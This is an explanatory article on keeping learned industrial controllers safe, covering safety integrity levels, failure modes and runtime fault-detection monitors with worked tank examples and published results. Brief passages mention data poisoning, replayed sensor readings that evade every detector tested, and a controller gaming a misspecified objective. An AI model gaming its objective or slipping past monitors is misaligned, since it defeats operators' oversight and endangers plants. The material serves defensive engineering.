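# Keeping learned controllers safe in factories: fault detection, diagnosis, repair and the return of operating data to training

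## What does a learned controller do in a factory, and how can it fail?

A learned controller is a program that sets valve positions, motor speeds, temperatures or robot motions using a rule it learned from data or in a simulation. In a conventional controller, an engineer writes the rule. Companies try learned controllers where equations describe the equipment poorly, or where goals conflict, such as keeping a heating network warm while buying electricity in the cheapest hours. The chemical maker ENEOS Materials and the oil company Aramco have used them on production equipment, though much of the research still uses simulated or benchmark systems.

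Engineers call the physical equipment and material under control the process. A process changes over the years as pumps wear, pipes clog and workers replace sensors. A learned controller is trained on data from before these changes, so it needs a kind of maintenance that a hand-written rule mostly does not.

### The feedback loop and the layers around it

Factory automation relies on feedback loops. A sensor measures a physical property, a controller compares the measurement with a target value (the setpoint) and computes a command, and an actuator such as a valve or motor carries it out. The next measurement shows the effect, and the cycle repeats. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, gives cycle times for these loops ranging from milliseconds to minutes. Loops are often nested, so that one supplies the setpoint of another.

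A small tank shows the arithmetic. Its base area is 2 m², liquid leaves it at a steady 0.5 m³ per minute, and it overflows when the level passes 4.0 m. Once a minute a learned controller reads the level and sets the inflow. With an inflow of q cubic metres per minute, the level changes over that minute by

(q − 0.5) / 2 metres.

An inflow of 0.5 keeps the level constant. At 0.9, the level rises 0.2 m a minute, so a tank at 3.0 m reaches the limit in five minutes. With the inflow shut off, the level falls 0.25 m a minute, and a full tank empties in 16 minutes.

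On a real site, this loop would sit among several layers of control. The bottom layer consists of PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controllers, which usually run on a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer close to the equipment. A PID controller adds three terms, which are proportional to the present error, the error accumulated so far, and how fast the error is changing. PID controllers dominate this layer, according to *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025). Their performance depends on tuning, which is difficult when a process is complex or changes with time.

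Many sites run model predictive control above the PID loops. The controller uses an explicit model of the process to predict the effects of different command sequences. It picks the sequence that best meets its objective within limits, applies the first step, and then repeats the calculation. It can work poorly when the process is strongly nonlinear or the optimisation takes too long. There may also be a scheduling layer above it that adjusts setpoints to follow prices and demand.

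The distributed control system (DCS) is the conventional computer system that runs a site's control loops and alarms. Its supervisory level sends setpoints to the local controllers and collects their data, and operators watch and intervene from the DCS screens. An alarm requires a person to act. An interlock is a fixed rule that automatically stops or blocks equipment when a measurement crosses a limit, for example by closing the tank's inlet valve when the level gets near the rim.

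For hazards that can kill people or wreck the site, engineers add a separate safety system with its own sensors, logic, and valves or breakers. Designers used to keep it physically apart from everything else. Some modern versions exchange information with the control system, but NIST points out that they must still meet the same safety standard.

### Safety integrity levels

That standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, which sets a target for how rarely a function may fail dangerously. For a function that works continuously, the target is a number of dangerous failures per hour. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009) reprints the 2003 text of IEC 61511, the international standard for the process industries, which has since been revised. Pilz's *IEC 62061*, an automation company's page about the corresponding standard for machinery,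 gives the same bands for SIL 1 to 3. The right-hand column converts the rates into years of continuous running.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

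Many interlocks go months without having to act. Their target is the probability of failing when needed, and for them SIL 1 means cutting the risk by a factor of 10 to 100.

Unless a company builds the ordinary control system to the safety standard's own requirements, the Bureau of Indian Standards text bars designers from assuming that it fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or counting on it to reduce a risk by a factor of 10 or more. The control system must also be separate enough from the safety system that control system failures do not compromise the safety functions.

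These limits matter even when a learned controller has no access to the safety system. The lowest dangerous failure rate a designer may assume for an ordinary control system is 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in 11 years. If the interlock behind that system fails once in every 100 times it is needed, an accident happens about once in 1,140 years. If a learned controller instead pushes the process far enough to need the same interlock once a year, an accident happens about once in 100 years. That makes the accident about eleven times as likely, even though the safety system is unchanged.

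Current accuracy figures suggest that a learned controller is too unreliable to serve as the safety function itself. *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, a 2023 survey by Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, compares the SIL 4 target with the 99% accuracy considered excellent in general machine learning and finds a gap of several orders of magnitude. The two figures have different units, so comparing them requires a conversion. The tank's controller makes 60 decisions an hour, so a 1% error rate would mean 0.6 wrong decisions an hour. Most would be harmless, since the next reading corrects them. But even if only one wrong decision in a thousand were dangerous, the rate of dangerous decisions would be 6 × 10⁻⁴ an hour, 60 times the highest rate SIL 1 allows.

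Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues also note that safety standards have not recommended AI techniques for safety-critical systems. Engineers struggle to explain how a neural network reaches its output, to write a complete specification for it, and to verify that it meets one. In practice, the learned controller therefore belongs to the ordinary control layer, and conventional equipment still performs the safety functions.

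### How engineers train a controller

One way to train a controller is imitation. Engineers collect records of what a skilled operator or an existing controller did in each situation, and fit a function, usually a neural network, that reproduces the action from the measurements. A related method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the expert's goals from the expert's behaviour. Bloor and colleagues cite researchers who used this method to recover an operating policy for a crystallisation process from a model predictive controller. Imitation takes little effort where good records exist, but the trained controller also reproduces the expert's habits, and its training data contains no examples of situations that a good expert never got into.

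Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. At each step t the algorithm receives the state of the process x, tries an action u, and receives a number φ for what that step cost. It then adjusts its rule, called the policy π, to bring down the expected total:

minimise over π: E[ φ(x₀, u₀, x₁) + φ(x₁, u₁, x₂) + … ]

For the tank, x is the level, u is the inflow, and φ might penalize pumping and distance from the desired level. Many of the early trials go very badly, so engineers run them in a simulator. Some then continue training on the real process to correct for the simulator's errors.

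An accurate simulator for training a controller can take a lot of work to build. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller for a heating network at a research factory of the Technical University of Darmstadt. The controller runs two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a heat store. Each of the four has three possible settings, which makes 81 combinations, and the controller picks one every 180 seconds. A training run covers seven simulated days, or 3,360 decisions. The developers calibrated the simulator against measurements from the real network, and over a two-day check its energy totals were off by 6% for electricity and 5% for gas. Several calibrated parameters, however, ended up at the edge of the range the developers had allowed, which points to errors in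 the model or the measurements that calibration could not remove.

### How much authority the controller has

A learned controller can have three degrees of authority, and the same bad output does very different damage under each.

A controller with advisory authority displays a recommendation, and an operator decides whether to follow it. This protection depends on the operator's attention, and an operator who has accepted five hundred sound recommendations in a row may not check the next one carefully.

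A learned controller with authority over setpoints writes target values into the existing control system, and conventional loops carry them out. The Darmstadt controller, for example, switches units on and off and selects their temperature setpoints, while the local logic still runs the pumps and valves. If the temperature in the middle of the buffer store leaves the range of 45 to 85 °C in production mode, the site's old rule-based controller takes over until the temperature is back within limits. The old controller serves as a fallback controller, a simpler and better understood controller that takes control when the learned one is no longer trusted. Bloor and colleagues describe another design of this kind, in which a learned scheduler sets economic targets and a model predictive controller below it keeps the process within its constraints.

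A learned controller with authority over actuators moves the valve or motor directly, as the tank's controller does when it sets the inflow. No conventional loop smooths a bad command before it reaches the equipment. Some designers reduce this risk by building the PID structure into the neural network, so that the network in effect learns how to tune a familiar controller.

In all three cases, the action the learned controller outputs (the proposed action) can differ from the action that reaches the equipment after any changes by operators, limits or fallbacks (the applied action). A log that stores only one of them will mislead later readers.

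### Kinds of failure

The simplest case is a sensor fault. Suppose the tank's level sensor sticks at 2.0 m while the true level is 3.0 m, and the controller sets the inflow to 0.9 to reach a higher target. The tank overflows five minutes later, although every reading was normal. If the interlock uses the same sensor, it does not act. The Bureau of Indian Standards text therefore restricts the sharing of devices between control and safety where one failure would both cause the emergency and disable the response. A plant can also have too few sensors, even if they all work. Each heat store in Darmstadt has three temperature sensors, and hot water settles in layers between them. Lademann and colleagues report that the amount of heat in a store cannot be determined accurately, and that most industrial sites have less instrumentation than theirs.

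Drift is a change over time, in the inputs or in how the process responds, that makes the training data less representative. Inputs can drift without a fault. For example, if a technician recalibrates a temperature transmitter that had been reading 1.5 degrees low, the new readings are more accurate, but a controller trained on the old ones will fire the furnace a little less than it should. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, list recalibration, signal noise and production tolerances among the ordinary causes of mismatch between training and use. They warn that performance can fall quickly once conditions move outside those in the training data. Their conceptual paper, written for a transport journal, explains the mechanism but does not measure it in factories.

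The process response can also change while the inputs look the same. Catalysts lose activity, boilers lose efficiency, and sites add machines. Suppose the tank's outlet clogs a little and the outflow drops from 0.5 to 0.4. An inflow of 0.5, which used to hold the level steady, now raises it by 0.05 m a minute, or 3 m an hour. A controller that reacts to the level will cut the inflow as the level rises, so the tank probably won't spill, but the level may settle permanently higher than intended. The integral term of a PID controller is designed to remove this offset. Standard reinforcement learning has no built-in equivalent, as Bloor and colleagues observe, and it doesn't guarantee stability either.

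A learned controller can also fail in an unfamiliar state, one that its training never covered. The Darmstadt developers started each simulated run from storage temperatures within set ranges, but the real network starts from whatever temperatures its stores are at. After a long winter shutdown, the stores might be colder than in any training run. A neural network still returns an action for such a state, and nothing in the action shows that the state is unfamiliar.

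A controller trained on a badly specified objective learns to do what the training rewarded, even if that is not what the factory needs. In the heating network, the training score adds the money spent on electricity, gas and maintenance to penalties for low temperatures, switching units on and running them too briefly. These penalties have no market price, so the developers had to choose weights for them, using the old rule-based controller as the reference. Had they set the switching penalty too low, the best-scoring policy might have been to start and stop the engines whenever the electricity price changed, which would have worn them out. The manufacturer specifies an average run of at least three hours. In addition to the penalties, the developers enforced a three-hour minimum with a hard block on the action, which applies whatever the weights are.

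Limits on the state can be badly specified too. Designers sometimes require that the process stay within bounds with a given probability at each step. The tank's controller takes 1,440 steps a day, so a 99.9% requirement still allows the level to be out of bounds for an average of 1.4 minutes a day.

Late or missing output matters because the process keeps running without it. If the network link drops while the inflow is 0.9 and the valve holds its last position, the tank level rises from 3.0 m to 3.6 m in three minutes and reaches the limit in five. A controller may also be too slow by design. The 180-second interval used in Darmstadt kept simulations fast and the learning problem simple, but Lademann and colleagues note that nobody analysed whether it captures everything that happens in the network.

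Tampering is deliberate interference with the commands, software or data. NIST's list of incidents that a site should prepare for includes unauthorised changes to commands and alarm thresholds, and false information sent to operators to hide such changes. An intruder who widens the permitted inflow range on the tank could allow a later mistake to push the inflow past its original limits. Learned controllers are also open to a slower attack, data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training records so that the next version misbehaves.

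Last, operators can lose the skill to take over. A kiln operator who has not run the kiln by hand for two years may have to take over when it is already in an unusual condition that automatic control cannot handle. Learned controllers may make the handover harder. Lademann and colleagues point out that even a controller that performs well can operate in patterns quite unlike the familiar rule-based ones. They raise this as a problem of acceptance, but an operator who does not recognise the pattern will also have trouble judging whether something has gone wrong.

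### Degradation and incidents on record

The learned controller ran stably on the real Darmstadt network but performed significantly worse than it had in simulation. This result measures the drop in performance from simulation to reality, not decay over months of service. The researchers chose this network partly because outside conditions hardly affect it, which let them repeat their experiments. It is also in a research factory, where a heat shortage does not lose a customer's order. A production site with weather, product changes and deadlines would probably be a harder setting.

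Field records are thin in this branch of industry because most studies of reinforcement learning for industrial energy systems, according to Lademann and colleagues, are done only in simulation. Simulations can't provide records of actual injuries or worn-out pumps. Official warnings don't fill this gap. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from CISA and other cybersecurity agencies, lists model drift and the loss of manual skills as known risks but doesn't say how often either occurs.

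Calculating a degradation rate would require the number of controllers in service, the hours they ran, and an agreed definition of degradation. One installation can't provide all of these, but a site with a fallback controller could at least publish how often the fallback took over. Three handovers in 1,000 hours, for example, would be a rate of 3 × 10⁻³ an hour. A handover is usually the protection working as intended, so this rate isn't comparable with the rate of dangerous failures in an ordinary control system, which designers may not assume to be lower than 10⁻⁵ an hour.

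Accident counts could also miss a learned controller that causes safety shutdowns every week. Layered protection turns most would-be accidents into shutdowns, and a site may log a shutdown under the interlock that tripped without naming the controller that caused it.

### The maintenance cycle

Keeping a learned controller fit for service is a cycle of detecting a fault, containing it, diagnosing it, repairing it, returning operating data to training, and releasing the controller. The clogged tank outlet can illustrate each step.

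A runtime monitor detects faults using software that checks the controller's inputs, internal state, outputs or effects while the process runs. For example, at an inflow of 0.5 the monitor's model predicts no change in level, but the sensor shows a rise of 0.05 m in a minute. The difference between prediction and measurement is the residual, and a residual that keeps the same sign minute after minute deserves attention. The next step is to contain the fault, before anyone knows its cause. The fallback controller can take over, or a safety filter can cut the proposed inflow just enough to keep the level within safe limits.

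Diagnosis then has to identify which fault produced that residual, since a drifting sensor, a leaking inlet valve and a clogged outlet can all do so. If the outlet is clogged, the remedy is to clean the pipe. Retraining the controller would only fit it to a defect that the next maintenance visit removes. If the learned rule is at fault, or the process has changed permanently, engineers repair the controller by changing it to remove the known fault while keeping the rest of its behaviour. Lademann and colleagues expect that after a lasting change to an energy system, developers may have to adapt the simulator, retrain the controller and search again for suitable training settings.

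Data return means sending operating records back to training. The tank's records now include a period when the outlet was clogged and another when the fallback controller set the inflow, and someone has to label both before a training program reads them. Release puts the changed controller into service. Engineers can run it first in shadow mode, on live inputs with its outputs disconnected, and keep the old version ready for rollback, a return to the version known to work. Release tends to be slow because stopping a continuous process takes days or weeks of planning, as NIST notes, and both the vendor and the site need to test a software change before it is installed. The process keeps ageing in the meantime, so some of the data used to train the new version are out of date by the time it takes over.

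## How are abnormal outputs detected while the process is running?

A runtime monitor combines a set of measurements into a score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Engineers can measure the inputs to the learned controller, the activations inside its neural network (the numbers its neurons pass to one another), the actions it proposes, and the response of the process. Checking the inputs can give warning before the controller acts, while checking the response works only after the equipment has moved. However, some faults, such as a clogged outlet, may appear only in the response.

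### Limits on size, speed and duration

A range limit raises an alarm when a value u leaves a fixed interval. A rate limit does so when u changes too much from one reading to the next:

u < u_min or u > u_max

|u_t − u_{t−1}| > r

Suppose the tank's inlet valve can pass up to 1.0 m³ per minute, and in a year of good operation the controller never changed the inflow by more than 0.2 in one step. A rate limit of 0.3 would flag a jump from 0.5 to 0.9, even though both values are within the valve's range. Range and rate limits are easy to read and test.

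Limit alarms are also coarse. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, added artificial disturbances to the records of a sodium test loop, a real research facility with 143 measurement channels, and checked the altered records with a limit alarm. The alarm produced no false alarms, but its median detection rate across eight kinds of disturbance was zero when values stayed within their permitted range and only 11% when Blakely let them exceed it.

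Limits can also depend on how long an error lasts. He, Schumann and Yu, in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, monitored a neural network that estimates from camera images how well a taxiing aircraft is following the centre line. One of their rules raises an alarm if the heading is more than 10 degrees off and has not returned to within 8 degrees about ten seconds later. Shorter errors do not raise an alarm, because the aircraft's ordinary steering controller corrects them. They ran the tests in a flight simulator.

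Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, propose checking the present, the recent past and the near future together. They argue that one wrong output rarely causes an accident in a well-designed system, but a run of them may coincide with some other failure. For the tank, a present-time check compares the level with its limit of 4.0 m. A check on the recent past might find that the inflow has swung between 0.3 and 0.7 every minute for 15 minutes, wearing out the valve even though each value is acceptable. A near-future check extrapolates the trend, so if the level is 3.6 m and rising by 0.2 m a minute, it predicts that the level will reach 4.0 m in two minutes.

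Kaakai and Raffi had results only for the present-time part, which they tried on a Renault production line. There, a learned model inspects photographs of welds, and the monitor checks whether each photograph is too dark, too bright or too blurred for the model to be reliable. LNE, a French testing laboratory, ran the monitor on 11,000 images. It caught between 90% and 100% of the images with medium or strong disturbances, depending on the type of disturbance, but between 21% and 32% of its alarms were false. This test is one of the few that used data from a working factory, although the model only inspects welds and doesn't control anything.

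### Normal values in abnormal combinations

A boiler's fuel flow and steam output rise and fall together. If the fuel flow is somewhat high while the steam output is somewhat low, each reading may be within its limits although the pair makes no sense. The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a combination is:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of current measurements, μ their averages in normal operation, and Σ their covariance matrix, which shows how much each measurement varies and how they vary together.

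Suppose the two boiler readings have a correlation of 0.9 and are measured in standard deviations from their averages. When both are two deviations high, d² is 4.2. When the fuel is two deviations high and the steam is two deviations low, d² is 80. For two normally distributed measurements, d² exceeds 13.8 only once in a thousand pairs of readings, so a limit of 13.8 raises an alarm only in the second case. A limit of three deviations on each reading would not raise an alarm in either case.

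With a hundred measurements, many of which carry nearly the same information, the covariance matrix becomes hard to estimate and invert. Principal component analysis gets around this by finding the few directions in which the measurements vary most. Engineers keep those directions and monitor two numbers:

T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + … + t_a²/λ_a

SPE = ‖x − x̂‖²

In the first formula, t₁ to t_a are the current reading's positions along the a retained directions, and λ₁ to λ_a are the variances along those directions in normal operation. In the second formula, the squared prediction error, x̂ is the reading reconstructed from those directions alone.

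The boiler needs only one direction, along which fuel and steam rise together with a variance of 1.9. When both readings are two deviations high, T² is 4.2 and the SPE is zero, because the boiler is under heavy load but fuel and steam keep their usual relationship. When fuel is two deviations high and steam is two deviations low, T² is zero and the SPE is 8, compared with an average of 0.1 in normal operation. A leak or a faulty sensor could cause this. According to Blakely, process engineers had settled on this procedure by the early 1990s. An autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress and reconstruct normal data, does a similar job for curved relationships. A large reconstruction error counts as an anomaly.

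All these methods depend on the period that engineers choose as normal. If a site makes several products and the monitor is trained on all of them together, flows typical of one product will look acceptable while another is running. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) calls this a blind spot and studies it on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used as a benchmark for three decades. The plant makes two products, in equal amounts in one operating mode and in a 90 to 10 ratio in another.

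### Inside the network, and between networks

Engineers can also apply the Mahalanobis distance to activations. They run the training data through the controller, record the outputs of one hidden layer, and compute μ and Σ from them. During operation, a large distance means the network is in an internal state it seldom or never reached in training. This is useful because a hidden layer responds to whatever the controller has learned to use, and not to variation that has no effect on its action.

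Monitoring a network's internal activations also has a weakness. Many networks use neurons that output zero for every negative input, so two very different situations can produce the same activation in such a neuron. There is little evidence from factories on this kind of monitoring. Kaakai and Raffi include internal states in their design, but their weld monitor treats the model as a black box.

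Ensemble disagreement needs several networks. Engineers train M of them on different random samples of the same data, give each the same input, and compute the spread of their answers:

z = (1/M) Σ (ŷ_m − ȳ)²

where ŷ_m is the answer of network m and ȳ is the average. Say three networks predict the tank's next level. In a familiar state they answer 3.00, 3.05 and 3.10 m, which gives a z of 0.0017. In an unfamiliar one they answer 2.9, 3.0 and 3.4 m, and z is 0.047, about 28 times as large. The networks agree where the data tied them down and tend to scatter where it didn't. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, caution that the spread is not a calibrated probability of a fault. Networks that learned from the same flawed records can also agree on the same wrong answer.

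### The response of the process

A response monitor tracks the residual, which is the difference between the predicted and measured response. How large the residual must be to indicate an abnormal output depends on the noise.

*Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems* (Lan, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) handles noise by predicting an interval instead of a single value. Its monitor, an interval observer, starts from known bounds on the process state, the disturbances and the sensor error. At every step it calculates the lowest and highest outputs the neural network could give for any input within those bounds. It then puts both values through the process equations and corrects the results with the latest measurement. If the equations and bounds are right, the true state always lies inside the interval.

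Suppose the tank's level is 3.0 m, give or take 0.01 m, its normal outflow is between 0.48 and 0.52 m³ a minute, and the sensor errs by at most 0.01 m. With an inflow of 0.5 m³ a minute, the next reading must fall between 2.97 and 3.03 m. The clog that reduces the outflow to 0.4 gives a reading of about 3.05 m and raises an alarm within a minute. A smaller clog that leaves an outflow of 0.47 gives about 3.015 m and raises no alarm, because bounds wide enough to rule out false alarms also hide small faults.

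Lan and colleagues use two alarm conditions. The first compares the control signal that reaches the equipment with the interval for the network's output, and the second compares each measurement with the interval predicted one step earlier. They tested both on a simulated car that follows another car and whose controller runs ten times a second. When they added a small oscillating error to the car's acceleration command, the first condition detected it, but only with intervals from an exact optimisation, which took 0.006 seconds a step on average. With intervals from an older, looser bounding method, it did not detect the fault.

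They then falsified the position of the car in front by up to 5 metres, or its speed by up to 1 metre a second. The second condition caught both faults, but the first missed them because the network's output hardly changed. A factory that checks only whether the controller's outputs look reasonable could therefore miss a serious sensor fault. The experiment covers three chosen faults in a simulation with almost noiseless sensors, so it doesn't provide a detection rate. The method also needs equations that many factories don't have.

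### Small faults that persist

The slighter clog raises the tank by only 0.015 m a minute, which is easy to lose in the noise of one reading but not in the total of ten. The cumulative-sum test, CUSUM for short, keeps such a total:

g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + z_t − k), with an alarm when g_t > h

Here z_t is the residual divided by its normal standard deviation, k is an allowance subtracted at each step, and h is the threshold. A second sum detects downward shifts. With k = 0.5, each step of a healthy process subtracts 0.5 from the sum on average, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. After a shift of one standard deviation, each step adds 0.5 on average, and the sum takes about ten steps to reach 5.

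The statistics-software company SAS publishes tables of the exact averages. The times below are those averages converted for a monitor that checks every 15 minutes for shifts in either direction.

| Threshold h | Average time between false alarms | Average time to catch a shift of one deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 167.68 samples (1.7 days) | 8.38 samples (2.1 hours) |
| 5 | 465.44 samples (4.8 days) | 10.38 samples (2.6 hours) |
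| 6 | 1,276.55 samples (13.3 days) | 12.37 samples (3.1 hours) |

Raising the threshold by one unit delays detection by another half hour and makes false alarms almost three times as rare. This trade-off is usually worthwhile, unless the process can do damage in half an hour.

For comparison, SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives one false alarm in 370 observations for a plain limit of three standard deviations. That limit would need about 44 samples, or 11 hours, to catch the same one-deviation shift. But it catches a three-deviation shift in two samples on average, compared with 2.57 for the cumulative sum with a threshold of 5, so it makes sense to run both.

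The averages are measured in samples, so settings copied to a loop with a different sampling interval give different detection and false-alarm times. The tank's controller reads the level every minute. If the residual has a standard deviation of 0.015 m, a threshold of 5 catches the slighter clog after about ten minutes, when the level has risen by about 0.16 m. It also gives a false alarm every 7.8 hours on average, or about three a day.

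After a restart, when a fault may be present from the first sample, engineers can start the sum at half the threshold. According to SigmaXL, this cuts the average delay from 10.38 samples to 6.35 but also shortens the time between false alarms from 465 samples to 430. All these numbers assume that successive residuals are independent and normally distributed. In a slow process, one high reading tends to follow another, and the real false-alarm rate can be much higher, so a site should also run the test on its own fault-free records and count the alarms.

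### Setting the threshold

Conformal methods set a threshold without assuming a normal distribution. Engineers collect n scores from normal operation that they did not use to build the monitor, sort them from lowest to highest, and choose the score at position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the false-alarm rate they will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. If a new normal score is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, it exceeds the threshold with a probability of at most α. A rate of 0.1% takes at least 999 scores, and with exactly 999 the threshold is the highest of them. At 15-minute steps that is ten and a half days of clean data. With only 30 scores, the lowest rate that the method can promise is 1 in 31, about 3%.

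The guarantee fails once the process drifts, because new scores then come from a different population than the old ones. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues suggest recalibrating monitors at set intervals as part of regular maintenance. But if the technician recalibrates the tank's monitor while the outlet is clogged, the monitor will classify the clog as normal.

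A false-alarm rate per check also understates the risk over a long run. At 0.1% per check, the chance of at least one false alarm in a thousand independent checks is 63%. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) limits the probability of a false alarm over a whole episode, however long it lasts. Its monitor accumulates evidence against a safety condition that should hold on average at every step. A gambler who starts with one coin and plays a fair game has at most a 1% chance of ever holding a hundred. If the evidence behaves the same way while the condition holds, an alarm raised when it reaches one hundred is false in at most 1% of episodes. This suits a batch reactor, where each run has a beginning and an end.

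### False alarms and the people who answer them

A monitor that checks every 15 minutes makes 35,040 checks a year. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about 35 of them produce a false alarm. Suppose that four real faults occur in the year and the monitor catches each with a probability of 95%. The share of alarms that are real is then

(4 × 0.95) / (4 × 0.95 + 35,040 × 0.001) = 3.8 / 38.8,

or about one in ten. Perfect detection would hardly change this, since 4 alarms in 39 would be real. A lower false-alarm rate would: at 0.01%, about half the alarms are real, and at 1%, about one in ninety.

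Faster sampling makes the problem worse. Blakely's detectors decide every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% therefore produces about three false alarms a day, or more than a thousand a year. If an operator needs 20 minutes to check each one, the monitor takes up about 350 hours of work a year for four faults. A site with twenty such controllers would get about 60 false alarms a day.

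False alarms cause needless shutdowns or lead operators to disregard alerts, according to *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The paper doesn't measure either effect, but an operator who finds nothing wrong nine times out of ten has reason to respond slowly to the next alarm. When the alarm also switches control to a fallback controller, each false alarm reduces production.

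Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring two high scores in a row, which delays an alarm by 15 minutes. If the scores were independent, this would reduce 35 false alarms a year to about one in 30 years, but successive scores are seldom independent, so the real gain is smaller. Producing scores less often also reduces false alarms. One of Blakely's neural detectors produced one score for every 20 from the others, and at the same false-alarm rate it would interrupt an operator about once a week.

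### Detection experiments in 2025 and 2026

Mittag and colleagues tested eight monitors on a reinforcement-learning controller that lands a simulated spacecraft. They trained each monitor on 30 normal runs and tested it on 20 runs for each of nine faults, which began at step 166 of 500. The task is not industrial, but several of the faults have industrial counterparts. The table gives the best-ranking monitor for six of the faults. Its second column is the probability that a faulty sample scores higher than a normal one, where 0.5 is chance. The delays are based on each monitor's own alarm threshold, and a delay of 334 steps means the alarm never went off.

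| Fault | Probability of ranking correctly | False-alarm rate when 95% of faulty samples are caught | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 |
| Stuck actuator | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Sudden change in the craft's response | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Gradual change in the craft's response | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
| Delayed readings | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |

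Bad sensors were easy to detect, but changes in how the craft responded, which correspond to worn pumps and clogged pipes in a factory, took most of the run to detect. The best monitor for those changes predicted the next state from the present state and action. It was slow because its alarm threshold was the highest score from held-out normal data. A monitor using simple statistics over a moving window ranked the sudden change almost as well (0.899) and raised its alarm after 27 steps.

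The cumulative-sum test scored 0.495 overall, no better than guessing. The SAS tables assume a steady average in normal operation, which a descending spacecraft doesn't have, so this result doesn't refute them. Mittag and colleagues found that many scores rose towards the end of a landing even without a fault. A continuous process that holds the same setpoint for weeks is much closer to what the test assumes than a landing or a batch process is.

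Blakely compared 11 detectors on the sodium loop and the Tennessee Eastman simulator, with the same disturbances on both and a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1%. Each figure is the share of disturbed samples that the best detector in a family flagged. The classical family includes principal-component monitoring, and the neural family consists of an autoencoder and a forecasting network.

| Change to the data | Classical, real loop | Neural, real loop | Classical, simulator | Neural, simulator |
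|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Small setpoint changes like an operator's | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Loss of sensor precision | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Oscillating flow | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Old readings replayed as live ones | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A buyer relying only on the simulator results might have chosen a neural detector for sensor drift, then missed nine in ten drifting samples on the real loop. Hartung and colleagues, whom Blakely cites, found a similar drop in performance when they took thirty methods from the same simulator to two pilot facilities.

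The classical detectors' high scores also call for some caution, because Blakely inserted the disturbances into recorded data, so no controller reacted to them, and trained the detectors on the undisturbed version of the test period. The loop also ran at steady state almost all the time. Blakely expects neural detectors to do better during start-ups and product changes, when a fixed description of normal operation no longer applies, but the records contained hardly any.

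Results from the simulator alone are hard to compare. *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026) reports an average ranking probability of about 0.77 over all 20 of the simulator's faults. Most studies leave out faults 3, 9 and 15, which researchers widely regard as undetectable, and this raises their averages. *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.896, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of faulty samples caught. But each of its test runs has 960 samples, with the fault present from the 161st onwards. If the score covers the whole run, a monitor that raised an alarm at every sample would score 0.91, even though it would be useless in a factory with four faults a year.

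### Does the monitor share the controller's blind spots?

A monitor that learns what is normal from the controller's own training data may fail in the same situations as the controller. Industrial groups in the French research programme behind Kaakai and Raffi's paper made it a design principle that the monitor must share no failure mode with the function it checks.

The experiments support the worry for faults in which each reading is normal but belongs to another time. None of the detector families in Blakely's study caught replayed readings on either process, and delayed readings were among the hardest faults for Mittag and colleagues to detect. The tank's stuck sensor is similar, because a level of 2.0 m appeared thousands of times in the training data of both the controller and the monitor.

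A physical model can reveal the stuck sensor. At an inflow of 0.9, the level must rise by 0.2 m a minute, but the sensor shows no change. The residual, the difference between the predicted and measured levels, is large after one minute, four minutes before the tank overflows. The prediction is based on the tank's dimensions and does not depend on the training data. A second level sensor would show 3.0 m immediately. He and colleagues design their monitor to receive such independent information, for example readings from redundant sensors.

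Independence is a matter of degree, however. Two level sensors in the same dirty liquid may foul together. If an intruder replays every channel from a period of steady running, the readings still satisfy the mass balance, and only a sensor the intruder can't reach would show a difference. Blakely tried a disturbance that moved related channels together so that the physical relations still held. Physical checks alone would have missed it. On the real loop, detectors that look for broken relations between channels flagged 2% of the disturbed samples, while the best classical detector flagged all of them.

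The physical model may also have the same source as the controller. The Darmstadt simulator's estimate of gas use was off by 5%. A monitor built on it would need a threshold above that error, so a boiler that wasted 3% of its gas could go unnoticed.

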